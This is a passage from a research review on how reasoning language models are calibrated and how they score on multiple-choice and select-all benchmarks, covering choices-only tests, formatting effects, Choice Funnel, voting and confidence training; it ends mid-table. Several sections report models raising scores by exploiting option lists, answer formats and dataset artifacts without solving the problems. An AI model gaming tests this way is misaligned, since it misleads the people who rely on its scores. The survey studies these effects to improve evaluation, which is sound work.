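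When the researchers made reasoning models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not consistently improve. The models remained overconfident on harder questions and rarely gave a confidence below 55%. Mei and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are overconfident is therefore compatible with the finding that they are better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts.

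Two other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the task. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than instruction-tuned models on tests that require a lot of reasoning. On factual tests, results were mixed, and small models trained to reason by imitating a stronger model's output were often worse calibrated. Open reasoning models also answered "I don't know" much less often. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between the two types of model on short factual questions, and suggests that such questions need little multi-step reasoning.

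### Results by study and measure

| Study | Design | Confidence measure | Effect of reasoning on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | five reasoning and six chat models | stated probability | better, but small on trivia and reading |
| *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* | six reasoning models and their counterparts | stated level | better in 33 of 36 comparisons |
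| Same study | general-purpose models with examples of slow thinking | stated level | better |
| *Thinking Out Loud* | reasoning and instruction-tuned models | stated confidence | better on reasoning tasks, mixed on facts |
| *Calibration Is Not Enough* | reasoning and instruction-tuned models, short factual questions | several | little difference |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | small reasoning and general-purpose models | another model's judgment | little difference or slightly worse |
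| Mei and colleagues | two reasoning models at three effort levels | stated confidence | better on average, worse on obscure facts |
| Lacombe and colleagues | one model at many thinking budgets | match with experts' labels | more overconfident within a few hundred tokens |
| *The Cost of Reasoning* | four models with and without step-by-step reasoning | token probability | worse in 13 of 16 pairs |
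| Same study | same models | self-assessment | better in 10 of 16 pairs |
| Same study | same models | agreement among ten samples | better in all 16 pairs |

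## What higher scores show about reasoning ability

A reasoning model may score higher than a general-purpose model on questions with listed options most obviously because it solves more of the problems, but at least three other explanations are possible. Each of those predicts that the lead would shrink under different conditions.

| Explanation | What the higher-scoring model does | The lead should shrink when |
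|---|---|---|
| Better solving | works out more of the answers | the questions need no working out |
| Better use of the option list | gets more help from the options | the models see no options |
| Better compliance with the format | gives more answers that software can read | a lenient reader scores the replies |
| Different willingness to add options | selects doubtful options more or less readily | both models know how many to select |

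More than one of these can be true. The first two are the hardest to separate because a list of options helps anyone who knows part of the answer.

### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, using five presentations:

- the options without the question
- the question and options together, followed by reasoning
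- the question alone, with a free answer
- the question first, then reasoning, and only then the options
- versions in which "No other option is correct" replaced one option, sometimes the correct one

The order matters because a model that sees the options first can use them while it reasons. Suppose the task is to solve 3ˣ + x = 30, and the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model can try each option and find that 3 works, but without the list it has to come up with 3 itself.

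Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw no options. Raman and colleagues say the difference was even larger for reasoning models. This can't be true of all of them, since o3 got 77.3% without options and so could gain at most 22.7 points.

Lucky guesses explain some of the gain. A model that can solve a share A of the questions, and guesses among k options on the rest, would score A + (1 − A)/k. Raman and colleagues call anything above this "exploitation":

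E = score with options − [A + (1 − A)/k]

With four options, o3's expected score would be 83.0%, so its E can't exceed 17 points. Nearly every model scored higher than expected from guessing, and E was generally larger for reasoning models.

But a model can also get a positive E from partial knowledge of the subject, without finding clues in the wording. Suppose it can solve half the questions, and on the rest it can rule out two of the four options and then guesses between the other two. It would score 75%, while the formula predicts 62.5%, so the extra 12.5 points would count as exploitation.

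Strict grading may also have widened the gap, because the program that checked the free answers compared numbers or mathematical expressions and could reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Some questions may be too vague to answer without the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by having people select questions with a single, specific answer and using a second language model to compare each free answer with the correct one. On 126 PhD-level science questions, scores still fell by over 20% without the options. The gap is therefore real, though probably smaller than 30 to 40 points.

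Choosing the option closest to a calculated answer accounted for only about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right with options and wrong without them, compared with 86% for Gemma 3 12B, a general-purpose model. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the mistake it made.

When models did all their reasoning before they were shown the options, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer scores. This test doesn't work well for most reasoning models, because they reason again once the options appear. The Qwen3 models are an exception, since users can switch their thinking off for the second step. Raman and colleagues compared these models' scores when they reasoned before and after being shown the options, and subtracted what each model could get from the options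 alone. The Qwen3 models still gained more from being given the question and options together than any general-purpose model did.

Options can also help for a less suspicious reason. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that reasoning models often reach a correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one, and that this does more harm on free-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones. A fixed list may keep a model from abandoning a correct answer. But options don't always help reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that these models did better without the list in the test about what story characters believe.

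### Answering with the question hidden

A choices-only test shows a model the options without the question, so any score above chance must come from the options or from memory of the test.

In Raman and colleagues' experiments, every reasoning model did better on this test than every general-purpose model. The best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. Harder wrong options did not reliably solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose from the options alone, and it got 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro has extra wrong options written by a language model, which may have made the correct ones easier to spot.

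To find out whether reasoning helps models answer from the choices alone, researchers need to test the same model with and without it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports this comparison for 12 models on three sets of 1,000 questions, using a model's thinking setting if it had one and a step-by-step prompt otherwise. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and question set when the question was visible, and in 15 of 36 when it was hidden. GPT-5 got 55.7% on grade-school science questions without seeing them. But more reasoning added little to choices-only scores, and GPT-5 mini's rose only slightly from low to high effort.

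The hardest set, graduate-level questions from many fields, gives the best evidence that reasoning helps models solve problems. When GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered directly, they scored about the same with and without the question, so they may have been relying mostly on the options. With reasoning, they scored noticeably higher with the question than without it.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a similar test with newer models on Ukraine's exam for appellate judges. He first removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 right with the question hidden. Ovcharov also compared direct answers with step-by-step ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 questions:

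| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct answer | Step by step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question hidden | 34.3% | 38.8% | 4.5 points (p = 0.14) |
| Question visible | 73.8% | 80.5% | 6.7 points (p = 0.001) |

Ovcharov concludes that reasoning measurably helps only when there is a question to reason about. Only the gain with the question shown is statistically significant, but it differs from the gain with the question hidden by just 2.2 points, which could easily be chance and is too little to support the conclusion. A separate result in the same paper is evidence against it. With the question hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6.0 points higher at its default thinking level than at its low one, a difference larger than the margin of error.

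The evidence better supports his broader claim that reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for choices-only success. DeepSeek R1 averaged 1,363 tokens per hidden question but did no better than chance, while Sonnet 4.6 beat chance with a four-token reply.

How well models can answer with the question hidden depends heavily on the format of the options. On a set of Swiss law exams, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both got 22.8% this way, slightly below chance. Every option was a reference, such as "i and iii", to statements in the question, so the options alone contained nothing to judge.

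Select-all questions usually list options that a model can judge on their own, and several correct options may reveal more about the answer than one would. In SATA-Bench's questions about EU laws, the correct options all describe one law, while the wrong ones are random. If five options concern fishing and the other ten have nothing in common, a model could select the five without reading the law. None of these studies tested models on select-all questions by showing them only the options, so we don't know how much this affects SATA-Bench scores.

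### Is choices-only success cheating?

Balepur and colleagues argue that much of it is not. They read 180 pieces of choices-only reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a large Qwen3 model on the grade-school questions, and found five main strategies.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | noticing that one option is a universal truth about living things |
| Eliminating false options | rejecting a food chain in which spiders eat grass |
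| Finding patterns | noticing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | inferring that it asks how to get reliable results |
| Using shallow cues | picking 1.5 because it looks like the "messiest" number |

A student who rejects the impossible food chain is using biology, which is what the question was meant to test. Guessing the question also takes some skill. When the models tried this, their guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time if they chose the correct option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. Shallow cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones.

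Other successes are accidental. One question asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

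There are two reasons for caution about the more charitable reading. First, a model might guess the question correctly because it saw the test during training. Balepur and colleagues found no exact matches but can't rule this out. Second, written reasoning may not show what led to the answer. The researchers found that another model could usually predict the chosen option from the reasoning, but this shows only that the two are consistent.

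In a small experiment, they also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways, once to answer directly and once, with reinforcement learning, to reason first. The version trained to reason was not much better at choices-only questions. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not mainly teach models to exploit options, at least models this small.

Whether elimination counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. It is a legitimate way to choose from a list, and a content moderator who works from a fixed list of labels can use it. But a score raised by elimination would be an inflated estimate of whether a model could diagnose a patient without a list of diseases.

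### Comparing scores with free answers

Chandak and colleagues measured how well different tests predict whether a model can produce the right answer itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, the hardest problems in a competition mathematics set. A mathematics-checking program judged whether the model's free-form answers were correct. The table shows how closely each method agreed with those judgments on Scott's π, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

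| Method | What the model sees | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | the question and all the options | 0.26 |
| Verification | the question and one option at a time | 0.43 |
| Answer matching | the question only | 0.97 |

In verification, the model sees each option in a separate prompt and has to accept the correct one and reject all the others. In answer matching, the model writes a free-form answer, and a second language model checks whether it means the same as the correct answer.

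In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model got the question right with options but wrong without them. Verification gave almost the right overall accuracy, about 50% compared with 52% for answer matching, but it often credited the wrong questions. At that accuracy, an agreement score of 0.43 means the two verdicts match on only about 72% of questions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice and verification. Answer matching grades the same free replies as the mathematics program, so the 0.97 shows only that two graders agree about the same text. Those two methods each require a new reply, and a model may solve a hard problem under one prompt and fail under another. Two sets of free answers from different prompts might also disagree sometimes. We would need to measure how often they agree to know how much of the disagreement comes from the options.

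Chandak and colleagues argue that questions with several correct options are essentially verification tasks. Since an exact match requires the right judgment on every option, eliminating one or two bad ones helps less than on a single-answer question. Exact match should therefore be a better sign of understanding than single-answer accuracy, but given the 0.43, it would probably still be an imperfect guide to what a model could produce on its own.

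We can't apply the 0.43 directly to a test like SATA-Bench, because the figure comes from one small model and from mathematics problems with one correct answer. A select-all question also shows all the options together, so the model can still compare them. Answer matching isn't an easy replacement, because each question would need a reference list of all its correct answers. And if the real task is to choose labels from a list, a free answer is the wrong standard.

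The scoring method can also change which models rank highest. When Chandak and colleagues replaced multiple choice with answer matching on MMLU-Pro, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output fell considerably in the ranking. Several small commercial chat models, such as GPT-4.1 nano, moved up.

### Evidence that reasoning models depend less on the options

The same DeepSeek model did best in a study that seems to support the opposite conclusion. *None of the Others*, by researchers at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, replaced the correct option in every question with "None of the other answers". This lowered reasoning models' scores less than other models' scores, though it should have lowered them more if reasoning models did well mainly by spotting the option that looks right.

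These are six of the 16 models on MMLU in English. The last column is calculated from the study's results, after subtracting the 25% that a model could get by guessing.

| Model | Original | Correct option replaced | Relative drop | Drop after removing chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 17% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 29% | 28% | 73% |
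| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% | 62% | 91% |

The relative drop makes Llama 2, a weak model from 2023, look almost as robust as o3-mini, because much of its original score probably came from chance and that part did not fall. When the scores are corrected for chance, the two reasoning models are still the best of these six. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 summary of the journal version, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco conclude that training for reasoning matters more than size.

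The advantage was smaller on a university-entrance exam that had never been public. In English, o3-mini fell 15 points, from 92% to 77%, and GPT-4o fell 16, from 85% to 69%. DeepSeek's model fell only from 60% to 54%, but its starting score is oddly low, since it got 77% on the Spanish version of the same exam. Perhaps some of its English replies had no readable answer, which would have lowered the starting score and made the drop look smaller than it was.

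A bias toward choosing "none" could also explain some of the result, because "none" was correct on every altered question. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and included a "none" option, reasoning models chose it 56% of the time and general-purpose models 30%, though it was correct only 25% of the time. The reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question.

With the question available, this explanation fits some models better than others. DeepSeek's 70B reasoning model chose "none" on 58% of the questions where that was the correct answer and 6% of those where it wasn't, compared with 46% and 10% for Llama 3 70B. The reasoning model did better on both, so it wasn't just choosing "none" more often. But QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, chose "none" on 36% of the questions where it was correct and 37% of those where it wasn't, which shows no ability to tell the difference.

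The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. To choose "none" for a good reason, a model has to reject every other option, and Raman and colleagues count rejecting options as a form of exploitation. A model could be unusually good at this and still struggle to produce an answer without being given options. That could explain why DeepSeek's model did so well in the UNED study but dropped when Chandak and colleagues ranked models by their free answers. For select-all questions, the results are fairly encouraging about reasoning models, since much of the task consists of rejecting wrong options.

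### Learning the answer format

Reinforcement learning rewards a model only if a program can extract its answer, so the model partly learns how to present answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) mentions a report by Xiaomi's model developers that the first steps of training mostly taught their model to present answers in a form the program could extract.

Researchers can measure how much of a higher score comes from formatting by scoring the same replies twice. A strict score accepts only answers in the required format, while a lenient score accepts any answer that is clearly correct. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the strict score rose much more than the lenient one, so formatting explained most of the apparent improvement. About 86% of the strengthening of the model's internal features happened in the first 50 training steps, when formatting changed most.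 But over another 2,000 steps, the lenient score also rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used a different control, models rewarded only for using the right format. Models rewarded for being confident in their answers generally did better, though on some tests the two groups were about equal.

Formatting probably matters less in comparisons of finished models, which have all been trained to follow instructions. It could matter more on select-all questions than on single-answer ones, because there are more ways to write a set of letters than a single letter. SATA-Bench recovered answers from nearly all the replies that broke the format, so formatting is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the larger models it tested.

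### The same knowledge with a different cutoff

Two models with the same knowledge can also get different exact-match scores. Suppose both assign these probabilities to the options in five questions. The cautious model selects every option above 75%, and the generous model selects every option above 50%.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Gold set | Cautious model | Generous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
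| 1 | 95% | 70% | 20% | 5% | A, B | A | **A, B** |
| 2 | 90% | 85% | 60% | 10% | A, B, C | A, B | **A, B, C** |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | 15% | 10% | A | **A** | A, B |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 55% | 5% | A, B, C | A | **A, B, C** |
| 5 | 90% | 40% | 70% | 10% | A, B | A | A, C |

Bold type marks exact matches. The generous model gets 60% and the cautious one 20%, although they agree about every option. The other measures show what happened:

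| | Cautious model | Generous model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 20% | 60% |
| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Count difference | −1.0 | +0.2 |

If both models knew how many options to select, each would take the most probable ones and get the first four questions right, for a score of 80%. The whole difference between them would disappear. Question 5 would still be wrong, because both models consider C more likely than B, and no cutoff can fix that. (Telling three real models the correct number on SATA-Bench raised their exact match by 21 points.)

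The generous model doesn't always score higher. On a test with four questions like the third and one like the first, the cautious model would get 80% and the generous one 20%. So if reasoning makes a model select options more readily, it could raise exact match on one test and lower it on another without changing the model's knowledge.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they say yes. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether prompts can change a language model's criterion without changing its sensitivity. The criterion shifted clearly in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to move, while sensitivity shifted clearly in only three. A thinking mode that changes the prompt template could therefore change the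 criterion even if the deliberation has no effect.

A single setting can change both sensitivity and the criterion. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that this happened when he varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Reasoning may well change both too.

In SATA-Bench, o3's higher precision and lower recall than GPT-4.1 would fit a stricter cutoff, while its slightly higher exact match might mean that it was also slightly better at distinguishing correct options from wrong ones. To find out, researchers would have to get a probability for every option from both models and compare how well those probabilities rank the correct options above the wrong ones.

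## Correcting the number of options and the confidence

If a model selects too few options or is overconfident in its selections, users can try several remedies before replacing it. All of them require some questions with known answers, to determine the direction of the errors and check whether the remedy worked.

Rewording the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it helped little on SATA-Bench. Numbering the options instead of lettering them raised average exact match for three models from 33.0% to 35.5%, although the models left out more options. Lowercase letters reduced exact match to 30.7%.

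### A separate decision for each option

A select-all question with nine options can become nine yes-or-no questions. Software shows the model the passage, the question and one option, reads the probability of "yes", and selects the option if that probability is above a cutoff. To set the cutoff, a developer tries values from 0 to 1 on labeled questions and keeps the one with the best score. This method removes the need to decide when to stop selecting options, but the model has to run, and repeat any deliberation, once per option, which is 9.4 times per question on average on SATA-Bench.

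Xu and colleagues used a cutoff on first-token probabilities for seven small models. Compared with that method, asking separate questions raised exact match by about 20 points for Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-14B, and by less than 3 points for four other models.

The seventh model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accepted nearly every option and got only two of 1,650 questions exactly right. Its selections were off by an average of 5.7 options per question, compared with about 5.8 for selecting every option. The prompt limited this reasoning model's replies to "Yes" or "No", so it had no chance to deliberate. A higher cutoff might have helped if the model gave correct options a higher probability of "Yes" than wrong ones.

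In Munot's October 2026 study, decision models did worse when they answered separate yes-or-no questions than when they chose from one list of options. The table shows how often each model recovered the exact set, first from the list and then from the separate questions.

| Model | Software tools | Text passages | Human-rights articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 57% → 31% | 62% → 29% | 52% → 44% |
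| d1 (Liquid AI) | 46% → 38% | 64% → 27% | 48% → 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (OpenAI) | 34% → 24% | 49% → 27% | 54% → 38% |

These figures use the best cutoff for each case, which ranged from 5% to 63% for the yes-or-no questions. With the obvious cutoff of 50%, the models recovered between 7% and 49% of the sets.

Separate questions do especially badly on the text passages, probably because those options depend on each other. In the question about which tennis player is older, neither birth date is enough alone. When Munot asked whether each passage "supports the answer", Jev gave the two correct passages 31% and 14%. When he asked whether each had information that answers part of the question, it gave them 63% and 52%, and no wrong passage got more than 10%. For both Jev and d1, a 50% cutoff would select nothing with the first wording and exactly the right set with the second. This is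 only one example, but it suggests that yes-or-no questions should make sense for each option on its own.

The expected calibration error (ECE) can also make yes-or-no answers look better calibrated than they are. It was 3 to 9 percentage points over all answers. But about half to three quarters of the answers had a probability of "yes" below 10%, and nearly all of those were about wrong options. Without them, the error was 8 to 18 points, and the remaining answers are the ones where the choice of cutoff matters.

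The two studies disagree partly because they compare asking about each option separately with different baselines. Decision models are built to assign probabilities to a list of options, whereas the small models on SATA-Bench put almost all their probability on the first letter or two. Separate questions are therefore most promising when a model handles lists badly and each option can be judged without the others.

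### Choice Funnel

Xu and colleagues designed Choice Funnel to select several options without asking about all of them. It works as follows:

1. Show the model all the options and read the probability of each letter as the first token of its reply.
2. Correct these probabilities for the model's preference for certain letters.
3. Select the most probable option and remove it from the list.
4. After the first selection, add "None of the above" to the list.
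5. Repeat until "None of the above" is the most probable choice, or until the model gives the option it selects a probability above 90%.

For the correction in step 2, the researchers shuffled the options in 10% of the questions to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of the option's content, then divided each letter's probability by that estimate. Suppose a model gives A 40% on average and the other three letters 20% each. If it gives A 50% and B 30% on a particular question, the corrected values are 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for A and 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for B, so the corrected answer is B.

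This example uses invented probabilities to show how the method could work on SATA-Bench's question about the wheat tender. The correct topics are wheat and grain.

| Pass | Most probable choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wheat 60%, grain 30%, barley 5% | select wheat |
| 2 | grain 70%, none of the above 20%, barley 5% | select grain |
| 3 | none of the above 80%, barley 10% | stop |

The method finds the right set in three passes, compared with six if each question were asked separately. If grain had reached 95% on the second pass, the method would have selected it and stopped.

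The paper's text and pseudocode contradict each other on the 90% rule. In the text, the procedure stops when the next option's probability falls below the threshold, but in the pseudocode it stops when the probability rises above it. The pseudocode is almost certainly right because, according to the paper, several correct options share the probability at first, and the last one left gets a much larger share. Under the rule in the text, the wheat example would stop on the first pass, because 60% is below 90%.

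These are the results for two general-purpose models and the small R1 model. A pass is one run of the model, and the figures for Choice Funnel include the passes for the letter correction.

| Model | Method | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Passes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | one pass with a cutoff | 3.0% | 87.3% | 35.7% | 1.0 |
| | yes-or-no questions | 25.5% | 78.4% | 72.4% | 9.4 |
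| | Choice Funnel | 29.3% | 83.3% | 70.2% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | one pass with a cutoff | 13.8% | 80.3% | 47.4% | 1.0 |
| | yes-or-no questions | 14.9% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 9.4 |
| | Choice Funnel | 19.9% | 78.7% | 56.2% | 3.0 |
| R1 Distill 8B | one pass with a cutoff | 8.9% | 72.2% | 45.8% | 1.0 |
| | yes-or-no questions | 0.1% | 40.3% | 89.5% | 9.4 |
| | Choice Funnel | 14.4% | 75.6% | 45.6% | 2.8 |

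For the five general-purpose models, Choice Funnel beat yes-or-no questions by an average of 4.6 points and used 64% fewer passes. But it may not be faster, because yes-or-no questions can all run at the same time, while Choice Funnel has to wait for each selection.

Most of the benefit comes from selecting and removing options one by one. Without the letter correction, Phi-3 still got 26.0%. "None of the above" is the more important of the two stopping rules. With that rule alone, Phi-3 got 29.2%, nearly the same as with both rules, but it needed about 50% more passes. The 90% rule mostly saved computation for Phi-3 and Llama, but it raised exact match for an older model, BLOOMZ, from 12.2% to 20.2%.

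Munot did not test Choice Funnel, but two of his experiments are relevant to its assumptions. When he removed the correct option that a decision model rated highest, the average probability of the next correct option rose from 11–19% to 53–71%. This supports removing each option after it is selected. The stopping rule looks less reliable. When he removed every correct option and added "none of the above", the models chose it for 79–88% of the lists of text passages, but only 7–37% of the lists of human-rights articles. Choice Funnel might therefore keep adding wrong options when the options are human-rights articles.

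Choice Funnel needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It would also need changes to work with a model that deliberates before answering. Once the model has written out its argument, the probability of the answer token is often close to 100% whatever the model chose, so the 90% rule would tend to stop the method after one option. Dropping that rule would avoid this, but would require a new deliberation on every pass.

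### Several samples and a vote on each option

Sampling works with any model that returns text. A developer asks the same question several times and counts how many replies include each option. The union contains every option that appears in at least one reply, the majority contains those in more than half, and the intersection contains those in all of them.

These rules affect under-selection very differently. Suppose each reply from a model has a 40% chance of including a particular correct option and a 10% chance of including a particular wrong one, independently of its other replies.

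| Rule | Chance of selecting the correct option | Chance of selecting the wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 40% | 10% |
| Intersection of three | 6% | 0.1% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 3% |
| Union of three | 78% | 27% |

A majority vote makes the model's usual decision more likely, so if it usually leaves out a correct option, voting makes the omission slightly more common. Taking the union of the options selected across samples corrects under-selection but adds wrong options.

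Karafyllis and colleagues compared the three rules in the competition on causes of news events. They used three replies per question, but five for Gemini on the final test.

| Rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5, development | Gemini 3 Flash, development | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, final test | Gemini 3 Flash, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.790 | 0.804 | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| Majority | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
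| Union | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.869 | 0.888 |
| Intersection | 0.784 | 0.806 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

The majority vote helped a little on the development questions and hurt a little on the final test. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance, so tripling the computation did not reliably improve results. The union did worst on the final test, probably because the partial-credit rule gives no credit for a set with a wrong option and few of those questions had several correct answers. It might do better under exact match on a test like SATA-Bench, where every question has at least two correct answers, but nobody in these studies tried that.

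Voting across different models was slightly more promising. Combining Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.926 on the final test, compared with 0.912 for the best of the three. But on the development questions, the combination scored lower than Claude alone (0.811 compared with 0.828).

A developer can also select an option when the share of replies that include it passes a cutoff. That share is a rough estimate of the probability that the option is correct, so the developer can tune the cutoff on labeled questions to suit the scoring rule. This takes more than three replies per question, since three allow only four possible shares.

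### Rules that make answers consistent

The largest gain in the competition came from simple logic applied after the models had answered. Karafyllis and colleagues wrote eight rules for finding contradictions in a model's selections. For example, a model can't select "None of the others are correct causes" along with another option. If two options have the same text, the model must select both or neither. Some rules compare questions about the same event, so an option selected as a cause in one question must be selected wherever the same text appears. The program reapplies the rules until nothing changes, usually after two rounds.

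These rules raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking from 0.828 to 0.884 on the development questions, without calling the model again. About 85% of the changed answers improved, and none got worse. On the final test, Claude's score rose from 0.904 to 0.952 and GPT-5.2's from 0.912 to 0.949.

Much of this gain depends on how the dataset was built. Of the 45 changes on the development questions, 33 came from the two rules about repeated option text. Few real tasks list the same option twice or ask several overlapping questions about one event. Automatic prompt optimization, which adjusts a prompt to raise its score, had also revealed that duplicates must be selected together and that "None" must stand alone. Karafyllis and colleagues describe both patterns as artifacts that a system can exploit.

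The general approach is still useful where a task has its own logical constraints. In SATA-Bench's news question, for example, a text about wheat is also about grain. A program could add "grain" whenever a model selects "wheat", which would correct a common kind of under-selection with almost no extra computation. The gain would depend on how many such constraints the list has and how often the model's answers violate them.

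### Training confidence before and after thinking

The remedies so far leave the model unchanged. A developer who can train the model can also improve its confidence estimates by including confidence in the reward. *CALIBER*, a June 2026 paper from Cohere Labs, has a model state its confidence twice, once before it thinks and once after it answers.

The two numbers have different targets because the model knows different things at the two points. Before thinking, it has only the question, so the target is the share of its sampled attempts at that question that are correct. After answering, the model can also take its reasoning into account, and the target is 1 if this particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for one attempt is

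R = c + f + [1 − (p_before − s)²] + [1 − (p_after − c)²]

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, f is 1 if the reply has the required format, s is the share of attempts that were correct, and the two p's are the stated confidences. A badly formatted reply doesn't earn the other rewards.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 6 of 8 attempts, so s is 0.75. In one of the wrong attempts, it gives its confidence as 65% before thinking. If it gives 20% afterwards, the reward for that attempt is 0 + 1 + 0.99 + 0.96 = 2.95. If it gives 90%, the last term falls to 0.19 and the reward to 2.18.

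Squared error encourages honest figures. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part doesn't depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p = q.

Training all the rewards together from the start didn't work well. All attempts at a question have the same target for the confidence stated before thinking, so if they also state similar figures, their rewards differ little and the model has little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained this confidence alone for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

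The table shows the ECE of the confidence the models state after answering, alongside the ECE of the same models trained only to give correct answers. All the training questions were mathematics problems with numerical answers.

| Test | 7B, correct answers only | 7B, *CALIBER* | 30B, correct answers only | 30B, *CALIBER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.025 |
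| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.399 |

These improvements are large and carried over to subjects the models hadn't trained on. Accuracy in mathematics was 0.9 points lower for the small model and 1.6 points lower for the large one. The mathematics results look slightly better than they should because the researchers used the same test to choose which stage of training to report, but they did this for every method.

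Calibration was still poor on obscure facts, where both models got only about 5% of the answers right. On the science questions, the 7B model's confidence also remained a poor guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.585, where 0.5 is chance.

Most of the improvement seems to come from rewarding calibration at all. A simpler method that elicits confidence only after the answer, and applies the same penalty, reduced the large model's ECE in mathematics from 0.162 to 0.029. Adding the earlier confidence estimate reduced it to 0.022. The earlier estimate made more difference on the science questions, where the simpler method reduced ECE only to 0.130.

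To test whether the targets matter, the researchers swapped them. The swapped version had a higher ECE on all three new subjects at both sizes, although it did slightly better in mathematics with the 7B model. For the 30B model, the training schedule could explain part of the gap, because the swapped version spent 400 steps on its first stage and the original spent 100.

The two confidences also show how much deliberation changes the model's assessment of its answer. On the new subjects, thinking moved the 7B model's confidence a little in the right direction, raising it by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

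To use this method on select-all questions, a developer could set c to 1 only for an exact match. The model would then learn how likely its whole set of choices is to be right. Only the ordinary reward for correct answers could teach it which option is missing.

### Learning when to withhold an answer

Well-calibrated confidence is most useful when someone acts on it, for example by withholding doubtful answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to teach Qwen3-14B, with thinking off, to withhold such answers. They used short factual questions without listed options.

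The scoring rule has a threshold t. A correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so the model should answer only when p is above t. The main tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%.

One approach used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or abstain. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector, a small add-on to a copy of the model, to judge whether an answer is correct. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions, and the researchers then adjusted its probabilities using 500 more questions. The baseline was the original model's estimate of whether its answer was true, adjusted using the same 500 questions.

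These results average the two thresholds. The reinforcement-learning row shows the best of four versions.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong when answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong when answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
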